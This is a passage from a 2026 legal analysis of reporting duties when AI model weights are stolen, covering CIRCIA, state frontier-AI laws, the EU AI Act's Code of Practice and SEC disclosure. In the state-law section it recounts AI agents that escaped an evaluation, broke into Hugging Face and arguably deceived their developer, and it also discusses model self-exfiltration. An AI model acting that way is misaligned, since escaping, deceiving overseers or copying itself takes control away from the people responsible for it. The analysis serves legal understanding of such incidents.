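Copying a weight file doesn't interrupt any service, but a substantial loss of confidentiality is enough by itself to make an incident reportable. The definition of confidentiality CISA uses includes protecting proprietary information. Whether a loss is substantial depends on factors such as the type and volume of data, and CISA expects that a "meaningful exfiltration of data" would typically qualify. One of its examples of a likely reportable incident is the deliberate, unauthorised removal of sensitive data, for instance by downloading it to a flash drive.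 Closed stock weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and the file is very large, so copying it should count as a substantial loss.

The theft of a single weights file probably counts as a loss of the system's confidentiality under the proposal, even if everything else on the system stayed private, because CISA's explanation treats the removal of data as a sign of that loss. A host could more convincingly argue that the system kept its confidentiality if the thief took only a small adapter that had learned nothing but an agency's house style. Losing an equally small adapter trained on patients' letters would be more serious because of the type of data.

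If the developer has already published the weights, copying the host's file reveals nothing. The intrusion might still be reportable, because CISA would typically treat an outsider's persistent access to a system as a substantial loss of confidentiality.

A theft that seemed too small to report can also become reportable later. CISA's example is a thief who leaks the stolen data or credibly threatens to. A host that decides not to report the loss of a minor model would have to reconsider if someone offered to sell the weights.

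#### Safety and disruption

Copying weights would rarely, by itself, have a serious impact on safety. CISA's examples include incidents that raise the risk of a chemical release or disrupt emergency calls. A thief might later use the model to attack a water plant, but CISA would require the incident itself to have caused the impact. Tampering is more likely to qualify. If an intruder altered a model that helps route emergency calls, the host or the call centre might have to report on safety grounds. Even without danger to people, serious tampering could count as a substantial loss of integrity.

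Copying also does not disrupt the host's business in CISA's sense, which concerns systems that stop working. Sales lost to a competitor with a stolen copy would not count. The host's response to the theft might count, however, because CISA explained that an incident can become reportable if a company shuts down part of its own operations to contain an attack. A host that took its government region offline for two days to find the intruder would therefore probably have to report the disruption, whether or not the theft itself was reportable.

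#### Weights left within reach

A misconfiguration that leaves weights open to the internet would not be reportable unless someone exploited it. Congress excluded events that put information in imminent but not actual jeopardy, and CISA's examples of events that need no report include a missing password that nobody has exploited. The law is narrower here than the defence safeguarding clause and FedRAMP's older rule, which both cover some potential losses.

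It is broader than the safeguarding clause in another respect, because CISA's proposal is not limited to actions taken through computer networks.

### Does the developer have to report as well?

In the ordinary case, the thief copies the weights from the host's machines, and the host must report the loss. CISA explained that a provider must report only if it is itself a covered entity and itself suffers one of the listed results. Harm to its customers is not enough. A host that loses a closed model from its own storage normally meets both conditions.

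The developer owns the stolen file but may not control the machines that hosted it. The last item in CISA's list, unauthorised access through a compromised provider, seems at first to describe the developer's position. Such an incident doesn't have to reach any level of seriousness to count, because CISA wants to see how far the compromise has spread even if each company suffers only minor harm. CISA traces this concern to incidents such as the SolarWinds breach, in which attackers hid malicious code in legitimate software updates.

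CISA's proposal would require a report only if the intruder reached "a covered entity's information system or network" or non-public information within it. A developer that rents machines and runs the model itself can hardly deny that the rented environment is its system. But on a service like Amazon Bedrock, the developer cannot enter the account that holds its weights, so the proposal, read literally, would not require it to report.

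CISA could reply that it defines an information system by how computing resources are organised and does not mention who owns them. It also wrote that it wanted to avoid a "blind spot" in which a company escapes reporting because an attack began with its supplier. The literal reading still seems better for a service like Bedrock, since otherwise the words "a covered entity's" would add very little. The gap matters less when the host reports the same theft, but the rule might not cover the host if, for instance, it is small and has no government customers.

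Whether the developer must report also depends on how the thief got in. If the thief exploited a flaw in the developer's own code or access controls, nobody has compromised the cloud provider, so the developer would have to report only if the theft caused one of the other listed results, such as a substantial loss of confidentiality. Under CISA's proposal, a reasonable belief that the access came through the provider would be enough to require a report, even if the host and developer disagreed about the cause.

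A developer might also challenge this part of the rule in court. The statute's minimum requirements refer to unauthorised access or disruption of operations "due to loss of service" through a compromised provider. If that phrase applies to access as well as disruption, a theft that interrupts no service falls below the minimum, and CISA can't require a report of it on this ground. CISA applies it only to disruption, which is more sensible because the loss of a service seldom gives an intruder access to anything. However, both readings are grammatical.

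### Could a defence report take the place of a CISA report?

The statute exempts an organisation that must already report "substantially similar information" to another federal agency within a similar time. That duty can come from a law, regulation or contract, so the defence clauses are eligible in principle. But the exception applies only once CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a way to share reports. According to Fein and colleagues, CISA's proposal did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify.

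CISA would publish a list of its agreements with other agencies, and a company would have to check that one covered its report. The other agency would have to request details functionally equivalent to those CISA requests, and it would have to receive the report early enough to share it with CISA before CISA's deadline.

A report under the safeguarding clause could probably meet these conditions. The clause gives a host 72 hours from discovery, which will usually come no later than a reasonable belief that a covered incident occurred. If both happened at once, a host that reported to the Defense Department in the final minutes would leave it almost no time to share the report. An agreement could solve this by having the department's portal forward each report automatically.

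A report under the cloud clause alone is much less likely to substitute for a report to CISA, because that clause sets no deadline in hours. A host that lost stock weights from a defence system that held no controlled information would therefore probably have to report separately to CISA.

Once the final rule is in force, section 681g will require any federal agency that receives a cyber incident report to pass it to CISA within 24 hours. CISA might therefore learn of a theft through the Defense Department even without an agreement. The host would still have to file its own report, because the exception applies only if there is an agreement.

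A company that used the exception would still have to keep records for as long as one that reported to CISA. Under CISA's proposal, a company would have to preserve its logs, forensic images and information about the stolen files for at least two years after its last required report, while the defence clauses require 90 days.

### How CISA could enforce the duty

Under section 681d of the U.S. Code, CISA can ask a company for information if it has reason to believe the company failed to report. That reason may come from press coverage or information the government already holds. For stolen weights, the first clue might well be a copy for sale online or a report forwarded by another agency.

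If the company has not given an adequate answer after 72 hours, CISA's director may issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce the information. If the company ignores it, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. The section sets no fine for a late or missing report.

A host that sells to the government could lose far more from being barred from federal contracts than from a lawsuit over a subpoena. If a company's failure to comply might justify barring it, the proposal would require CISA's director to refer the matter to the Department of Homeland Security official who decides such cases. The director could also refer a failure connected with a federal contract to the contracting official or the Attorney General.

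### What happens to a report

The law protects companies that report on time. Under section 681e of the U.S. Code, federal, state and local governments may not regulate a company using information obtained solely from its report, unless they accept the report as a way to meet their own reporting rules. The report is exempt from freedom of information laws, submitting it does not waive trade secret protection, and nobody can use it as evidence in court.

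Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a required report. A host that had promised a developer confidentiality could therefore tell CISA about the theft without being sued for doing so. The developer could still sue over the theft itself, but could not use evidence that the host created solely for the report.

These protections do not cover information that a company provides only after a subpoena. CISA can pass that information to prosecutors or regulators if the information may justify a case against the company. Reporting on time is therefore much safer than waiting to see whether CISA finds out. The proposal would also let the government use a report to investigate or prosecute the theft of trade secrets, which could help a developer whose weights were stolen.

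CISA must make each report available to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours of receiving it. When it shares information with infrastructure companies or the public, it must conceal which company reported. Neither the statute nor the proposal requires the host or CISA to notify the developer. Fein and colleagues advise companies to update their contracts so that suppliers must promptly tell them about incidents that may trigger a CIRCIA report.

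### The dispute over breadth

Companies have objected to the proposal's breadth since 2024. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reports that many commenters asked CISA to narrow the rule, reduce its burden, and align it with other federal requirements. CISA held town halls in June 2026 to hear more feedback.

According to Fein and colleagues, many speakers wanted CISA to cover fewer companies, and many wanted it to drop the size test. Several argued that the broad definition of a reportable incident would flood CISA with reports of little value. CISA did not commit to any change, but it repeatedly asked speakers for specific wording and objective criteria. Fein and colleagues interpret these requests as a sign that CISA may make targeted clarifications.

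Speakers also complained about how much they would have to report within 72 hours. CISA replied that a company could file what it knew and add the rest later. Some warned that a collection of reports describing companies' defences and unrepaired weaknesses would attract attackers. CISA acknowledged the risk and invited suggestions for reducing the information collected.

CISA's main argument for covering many companies is that Congress restricted the kinds of incident the agency can ask about. If CISA also covered few companies, it would receive too few reports to recognise a pattern and warn others. The objection that broad coverage would produce low-value reports is reasonable for a stolen laptop or a brief website outage, but weak for stolen weights. Thefts of closed weights from a host should be uncommon, and one report could prompt other hosts of the same model to check their copies.

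Some of the proposed cuts would affect the coverage of weights more than others. If CISA dropped the size test, a host with federal customers would still be a covered entity, but a large developer with only private customers might not be. CISA could also limit the rule to incidents that affect critical systems, as some commenters had asked before the 2024 proposal. A host could then argue that a store of model files is not critical, because the service can run for some time without it. CISA rejected that limit in 2024, partly because companies would have had to decide in advance which of their systems were critical.

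Duplicate reports were another complaint. CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to loosening its test for similar reports. According to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. Fein and colleagues expect the rule's requirements to stay much the same overall.

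### The Monday case under the proposal

If the Monday case happened in early December 2026, before the final rule took effect, CIRCIA would not require anyone to report it. Under the proposed rule, the host would be a covered entity in all three variants because it knowingly provides a computing service to a federal agency. Copying a closed model would very probably be a substantial loss of confidentiality.

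The host has 72 hours to report from when it reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred. It saw an unknown party copy the file on Monday at 09:00, and CISA wrote that a company may not delay its report until it has confirmed that someone acted without authority. The host could argue that the 72 hours started on Tuesday at 15:00 only if Monday's evidence also had an innocent explanation, such as a scheduled backup. The developer's period starts when the developer itself reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred, which could not have been before the host told it on Thursday.

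| Company | Start of the 72 hours | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Host, if Monday's evidence was clear | Monday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 |
| Host, if Monday's evidence was ambiguous | Tuesday 15:00 | Friday 15:00 |
| Developer, if it has a duty to report | Thursday 09:00 | Sunday 09:00 |

The developer would probably have to report by the Sunday deadline if it rented the machines and ran the model itself. If the host ran the model on a service like Bedrock, the developer could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report.

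Suppose the thief then threatens to publish the weights, and the developer pays on Friday at noon. The proposal's definition of a ransomware attack includes compromising the confidentiality of data to extort money, so the definition can cover this threat even if the thief never locks a machine. If the attack was on the developer's own rented system, the developer could report the theft and the payment together by Sunday at 09:00. If it owed a report only for the payment, that report would be due on Saturday at noon.

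In Variant A, a host under FedRAMP's 2026 rules may have no duty to tell anyone in government about the stolen stock weights. CIRCIA would require the host to report the theft to CISA. If the host reported on Thursday at 09:00, CISA would have until Friday at 09:00 to make the report available to the appropriate federal agencies, which might not include the customer.

In Variant B, the host's reports to CISA and the Defense Department would both be due on Thursday at 09:00. The host would have to file both unless the two agencies had an agreement.

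In Variant C, the host would not need to decide whether the fine-tuned weights are controlled information, because the proposal applies either way. The agency would not have to file a CIRCIA report for incidents it must already report to CISA under FISMA. A private customer could have its own duty to report. If a large hospital kept a model fine-tuned on its patients' records in its own cloud account, and a thief reached the model by compromising the host, the hospital would have 72 hours to report the incident from when it reasonably believed the incident had happened.

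## Which AI laws name model weights, and when do they require a report?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois name model weights. They require the developer of a leading AI model to report the theft of its weights, but normally only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The reporting duty in the European Union's AI Act also depends on harm. A code of practice written under the Act comes closer to covering theft without harm, and it gives the developers that signed it five days to report.

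### Three state laws with one definition

California acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the developer's own later fine-tuning. The law encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller general-purpose models but does not require it.

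Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025. On 27 March 2026, she signed an amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which repealed the earlier text and replaced it with one much closer to California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the amendment as the final version. The Illinois General Assembly followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

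| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Frontier developers |
| Harm that a weight theft must cause | Death or bodily injury | Death or bodily injury | Death or bodily injury |
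| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining, or having grounds for a reasonable belief, that it occurred | 72 hours from having grounds for a reasonable belief that it occurred |

The duty to report applies regardless of a developer's revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes of the New York law. In California and New York, however, only large frontier developers face penalties, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation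 and up to $3 million for each later one. The version of the Illinois bill that the Senate passed had the same amounts as New York's law.

A report under any of these laws can be short. It includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a brief description. The report is exempt from public records requests.

### The injury condition

The laws call a reportable event a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three define it identically. It can be any of four things:

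- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury" (exfiltration means removing the weights from the systems that hold them)
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

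The weights provision covers unauthorised access, tampering and exfiltration, but not a misconfiguration that nobody exploited. The injury condition probably applies to all three. A lawyer might argue that it applies only to exfiltration, the last item in the list, so that unauthorised access is reportable by itself. But a developer would then have to report an intruder who opened the file, and would not have to report one who copied it if no injury resulted. The bill's history also supports the broader injury condition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis from the last days before the bill passed, lists a recent amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

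Some summaries omit the injury condition. For example, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the Illinois definition includes "the unauthorized access or modification of the model weights". A developer that relied on this wording would think it had to report every theft.

Summaries of SB 53 also differ on whether property damage is enough, because the statute defines a critical safety incident twice. The definition in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code governs reporting, and its weights provision requires death or bodily injury. The definition in section 1107 of the Labor Code adds "damage to, or loss of, property" and applies to all foundation models, not just the largest. But the Labor Code definition only identifies which employees the whistleblower chapter protects, and it creates no duty to report. A theft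 that causes a developer large financial losses but no death or injury is therefore outside the weights provision.

The first version of New York's law would have covered many such thefts. According to the National Law Review, it required a report within 72 hours when the theft, unauthorised access or escape of weights gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If an unknown party had copied a leading model, that would probably have qualified. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* said New York's bill closed a loophole that California had left open, and quoted a critic who called the exfiltration of weights "a huge, huge red flag". The 2026 amendment then adopted California's wording, which has the same loophole.

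### How a theft could later become reportable

Even a slight bodily injury is enough, but it is hard to show that the injury resulted from the theft. The developer can't see how a thief uses the copy, and an attack planned with a stolen model may leave much the same evidence as one planned with a model that anyone can download. The developer might learn of the connection only if the police recovered the attacker's computer.

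Tampering is easier to connect to an injury, because the altered model is still on the host's machines. Suppose an intruder changes the weights of a model that a hospital uses to check drug doses, and a patient receives too high a dose. The host's records may show the change to the file, and the hospital's log may show the model's wrong answer.

Under the weights provision, there is no critical safety incident until someone is hurt. If a theft in March leads to an injury in September, it becomes reportable in September at the earliest. California then gives the developer 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that the stolen copy caused the injury, even if it isn't certain. New York's text also mentions a determination that an incident has occurred, but a developer would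 be unwise to wait for one, because requiring it would leave the words about reasonable belief with no effect.

All three laws set a faster deadline for emergencies. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident threatens someone with imminent death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, this rule does not cover a thief who is about to misuse a stolen model, because it applies only once a critical safety incident exists, and a theft is not one until it has hurt somebody. The rule would still cover other cases, such as when one injury suggests that others will follow. A developer that knew of a planned attack would be reckless to stay silent because of this gap, and nothing in the laws stops it from calling the police.

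### Could another part of the definition catch a theft?

A catastrophic risk must be a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Property includes intangible property, so a regulator could argue that the weights of a leading model are worth more than $1 billion and that their theft is itself a catastrophic loss.

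That argument normally fails because the incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as theft or extortion. When a person copies a weight file, the model does none of these. The California and New York laws also exclude losses in the value of equity, so a fall in the developer's share price would not count.

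The argument for a duty to report is stronger if an AI agent steals the weights. Arnold and Llerena recount that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model host Hugging Face, apparently without human instruction. An agent built on a frontier model could do the same to another host and copy another company's weights. This would be the kind of cyberattack the laws describe, but the size of the loss would remain in dispute. The owner would still have its file and would have lost only exclusive control of it, so a court would have to decide what that control was worth. The developer of the attacking model would have the clearest duty to report, but it might not know what its agent had taken.

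The loss-of-control category adds little to the duty to report stolen weights because it also requires death or bodily injury. Theft alone does not meet it, even though the developer has lost control of the model in an ordinary sense.

Only the deception category requires no harm. Arnold and Llerena applied it to the Hugging Face intrusion, which began when OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI. The definition also requires the agents to have acted outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". They thought this was arguably met too, because OpenAI had meant to test hacking skills in a closed environment. The hardest element to satisfy was a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the incident injured nobody and cost little. They concluded that the laws may not have required a report.

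Most weight thefts would fail this test much earlier, because the deceiver must be a frontier model. A model that secretly copied its own weights to an outside machine might meet that requirement, but an employee who lied to the security team would not. The model must also defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, and on a service like Amazon Bedrock, the controls around the weight file belong to the host. A court might treat the host's safeguards as ones the developer arranged, but the definition doesn't mention a host.

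### Does the host ever owe the report?

A host that only stores and runs a model owes no report under these laws. They require a frontier developer to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". Some cloud companies also train large models and may therefore be frontier developers themselves. But "its" most naturally refers to models the company trained, so the company would have to report incidents involving those models, but not incidents involving models it only hosts.

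A host may report voluntarily. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a state portal where the public and developers can report critical safety incidents confidentially. New York and Illinois must set up similar channels.

None of the three laws requires the host to tell the developer about a theft. If the host stays silent, the developer may not discover the theft, in which case its reporting period does not start. New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. This could help the developer blame a careless host in court, but it doesn't make the host responsible for reporting the theft.

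Fine-tuning makes it less clear whose model an incident concerns. Three trade groups, whose letter appears in the California Legislature's Assembly floor analysis *SB 53* (2025), complained that the bill did not reflect the number of companies that work on a model. They wanted it to state that a developer's obligations end once an unaffiliated company has substantially modified the model. The enacted law contains no such limit. If an agency fine-tunes a frontier model, and the fine-tuned model is stolen and later injures someone, the original developer may well have to report, because most of what the thief took is the developer's work. The agency would be very unlikely to count as a frontier developer, since fine-tuning seldom needs anything close to the computing power used to train a frontier model.

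### Indirect pressure to disclose

SB 53 can make a developer's own promise to report a theft enforceable. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer and how it responds to critical safety incidents. The developer must follow the framework or face the same penalty as for a missed report. If the framework promised to notify the government of any stolen weights, California's Attorney General could enforce that promise even if nobody was hurt. New York's law works the same way from January 2027, and Illinois will require frameworks from January 2028. But no state requires a developer to make such a promise.

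It is also unclear whether weights still count as "unreleased" once customers can use the model through a host. They probably do, because customers receive the model's answers but not the weights themselves. A developer could argue that "unreleased" refers only to models not yet on sale.

The laws restrict what a developer may say after a theft. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It can stay silent about stolen weights, but it would take a legal risk by continuing to assure the public that the weights were safe.

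News of a theft could also come from the developer's staff. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from silencing or punishing employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Labor Code defines these incidents more broadly, so the protection also covers staff who guard weights against thefts that would damage only property. It does not cover the host's employees, and the legislature removed contractors before the bill passed.

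### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents without undue delay. They must report to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A provider is normally the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

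Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Copying a weight file does not obviously lead to any of these. The best argument for counting it is that the theft seriously harms the developer's property, although the definition's other items suggest that legislators were thinking of harm to the public. If the weights contain personal data, a theft made possible by poor security might also involve a breach of data protection obligations. In either case, taking a file from storage might not count as an incident "of an AI system". A provider relying only on the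 Act could reasonably doubt whether it had to report.

### The Code of Practice and its five days

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, removes much of that doubt for the companies that signed it. Independent experts drafted it to show providers how they can comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security sets a deadline for the first report according to what the model's involvement led to:

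| Result | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The Code gives "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. The brackets show that the drafters meant to include both theft of the weights and a model copying itself. The five-day reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. The signatory then updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

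The Code gives each of the harms in Article 3 of the Act its own deadline, so the separate five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would have very little use unless a breach could be reportable by itself. A signatory might object that the Code can't enlarge the Act, and that the five-day deadline therefore only determines how quickly to report a theft that is already a serious incident because it caused one of those harms. But waiting for that harm would depart from the plain sense of what the signatory agreed to.

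The Code is voluntary. By August 2025 its signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting deadlines, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply. A provider that hasn't signed is therefore bound by the Act's harm-based definition but not by the Code's five-day deadline.

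The Commission's power to enforce the Act against these providers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It imposes fines for breaching the Act, not the Code, but must consider a provider's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount. A signatory that concealed a theft would struggle to argue that it had acted in good faith.

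A host does not become the provider of another company's model by running it. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, even a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the Code as providers of their own models, so their signatures do not oblige them to report thefts of models they host for others.

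A report to the AI Office could eventually reach American officials. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the Act, which allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries under suitable confidentiality agreements.

The American and European triggers compare as follows.

| Event | US state laws | AI Act alone | Code signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
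| Weights copied, no further harm | Normally no report | Doubtful | Report within 5 days |
| Weights altered, no further harm | Normally no report | Doubtful | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |
| Weights left within reach, nobody known to have taken them | No report | No report | Probably no report |
| Copying or tampering that leads to a minor injury | Report | Doubtful | Report within 5 days |

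### A federal duty and the state laws

Three bills before Congress in December 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would regulate frontier AI. None is law, so none requires anyone to report stolen weights.

Each state law lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then comply with the state's reporting rule by following the federal one. New York would still require the developer to send it copies of the federal reports when filing them. Illinois has the strictest test for designation because the federal rule must also require independent audits.

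The pending CIRCIA rule on critical infrastructure would be a poor candidate for designation. It would cover far more weight thefts than the state laws do, but those laws also require a designated federal rule to be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk from AI, and CIRCIA is a general rule about cyber incidents.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A developer could rely on this exception if it sold directly to the Defense Department on terms that barred it from disclosing an incident to anyone else. The exception would not cover a developer whose only contract was with the host.

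### The Monday case under the AI laws

If the Monday case happened in early December 2026, SB 53 would be the only one of the three state laws in force. There is no sign of injury, so the developer would not have to report to California in any of the three variants. The result would be the same in New York and Illinois after 1 January.

Suppose the developer learns at 09:00 on a Monday in February 2027 that someone used the stolen copy to plan an assault that injured a person the week before. Its reports to New York and Illinois would be due at 09:00 that Thursday, and its report to California would be due 15 days after the discovery, on a Tuesday. The New York and Illinois laws would probably apply even though the theft took place before they took effect, because no critical safety incident occurred until the injury.

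The EU's rules could require a report in December. In Variant A, the developer has signed the Code and sells the same stock model in Europe. It learns of the theft on Thursday at 09:00, so its first report to the AI Office is due the following Tuesday, eight days after the host first saw the copying. If the host had developed the model itself, it would have been aware of the copying on Monday, and its report would be due on Saturday. The stolen copy's location in an American government region probably makes no difference, because the duty concerns the provider's model rather than a particular copy.

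The answer is the same in Variant B. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but a developer that sells the same weights to everyone can't claim that exclusion for the model.

In Variant C, the fine-tuned model was probably never on the European market. If the stolen file contains the whole model, the thief has a near copy of the stock weights, and a signatory should report the theft by Tuesday. If the file is only an adapter, it is useless without the stock weights, and the developer could reasonably decide that its own model's weights had not been taken.

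## Do investors, European cyber regulators or export authorities have to be told?

Stolen weights can matter legally even if they contain no protected data and the theft injures nobody. They may account for much of a developer's market value, they are normally a trade secret, and a government may want to control which countries obtain them. US securities law, the EU's cyber security rules and US export controls address these concerns. When the stolen file holds stock weights, the securities and cyber security rules are likely to require a report, but the export controls are not.

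### What a listed company must tell its investors

Companies listed on a US exchange report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K, which is public. Item 1.05 covers cybersecurity incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that a company must disclose an incident's nature, scope and timing, along with its actual or reasonably likely impact, within four business days of determining that the incident is material. The company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

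Item 106 of the SEC's Regulation S-K defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or any information in them. The definition covers any type of information, so copying or altering weights fits it. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2023, it said that an accident can also be an unauthorised occurrence. A misconfiguration that leaves weights open to the internet could therefore count, though investors would seldom care about it without some sign that an outsider had found the file.

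A company's information systems include those it uses as well as those it owns. A developer that runs its model on rented machines plainly uses them, so a theft from the host's machines can be the developer's incident too. In 2023 the SEC refused to exempt incidents on outside providers' systems.

The definition covers systems organised to handle the company's information in support of its operations. That seems to include the account where a service like Amazon Bedrock stores the weights, because the account exists so that the developer can earn money from its model. The developer could argue that only the host uses the account, since the developer can't enter it, but that reading would let a company put its most valuable file on someone else's computers and never have to disclose the loss of that file under Item 1.05.

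The SEC does not generally expect a company to question its providers outside their regular channels of communication, so if the host does not tell the developer about an exposure, the developer has nothing to assess.

### Would the theft be material?

An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC sets no minimum loss, and companies must consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness as well as the immediate cost.

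For a company that mainly sells access to closed models, the theft of its newest weights would very probably be material. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) examined a $965 billion valuation of Anthropic before the company went public, and that valuation makes sense only if customers have to pay Anthropic to use its models. Theft of a model the developer has already replaced would matter less. An adapter fine-tuned for one agency might matter little to investors, unless losing it endangered a large government contract.

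A large host could reach a different conclusion about the same theft, because it does not own the file and one developer's model may bring in only a small part of its revenue. But other developers may move their weights elsewhere, and the file's owner may sue. A small listed company that hosts models for only a few developers could hardly call those consequences immaterial. A host with a large stake in the developer must also consider how the theft affects its investment. The SEC accepted in 2023 that an incident at a provider might require disclosure by the provider, its customer, both or neither.

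The four business days start when the company determines that the incident is material. The SEC sets no fixed deadline for that decision, but the company must make it without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, so it can't put off a board meeting to gain time or wait until it knows everything. According to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity*, a company that does not yet know the impact of a material incident should file under Item 1.05 and amend the filing later.

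A company that has not decided whether an incident is material can disclose it voluntarily under Item 8.01, which covers other events. If it later finds the incident material, it must file under Item 1.05 within four business days of that finding. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to these filings, gives an example of each. Upbound Group disclosed incidents under Item 8.01 in 2026 and said they were not material based on the facts it had. River Financial Corp filed under Item 1.05 on 25 June 2026 and amended its filing three times over the next five weeks.

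#### Delay for national security

A company can delay the filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifies the SEC in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances involving national security, the Attorney General can add up to another 60 days. Any delay beyond that needs an order from the SEC.

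The company has to request a delay quickly, because a pending request does not stop the four-day deadline. A developer might get one if disclosing the theft would reveal a flaw that other hosts had not yet fixed, or would alert a foreign intelligence service that investigators were watching. Embarrassment alone would not be sufficient grounds. The delay applies only to the SEC filing, so a host would still have to file its other reports on time.

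#### Which developers must file

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have been listed for years. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, as ArcaMax reported shortly before SpaceX went public. SpaceX listed in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX would have to judge whether a theft from xAI mattered to the whole group, including its rockets and satellites, so the same loss might be material for Anthropic but not for SpaceX.

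OpenAI filed for an offering on 8 June 2026, according to PitchBook. A company's Form 8-K duties begin when its registration takes effect, not when it files. A developer that stays private has no duty under Item 1.05, however valuable its weights are.

#### Attempts to remove the rule

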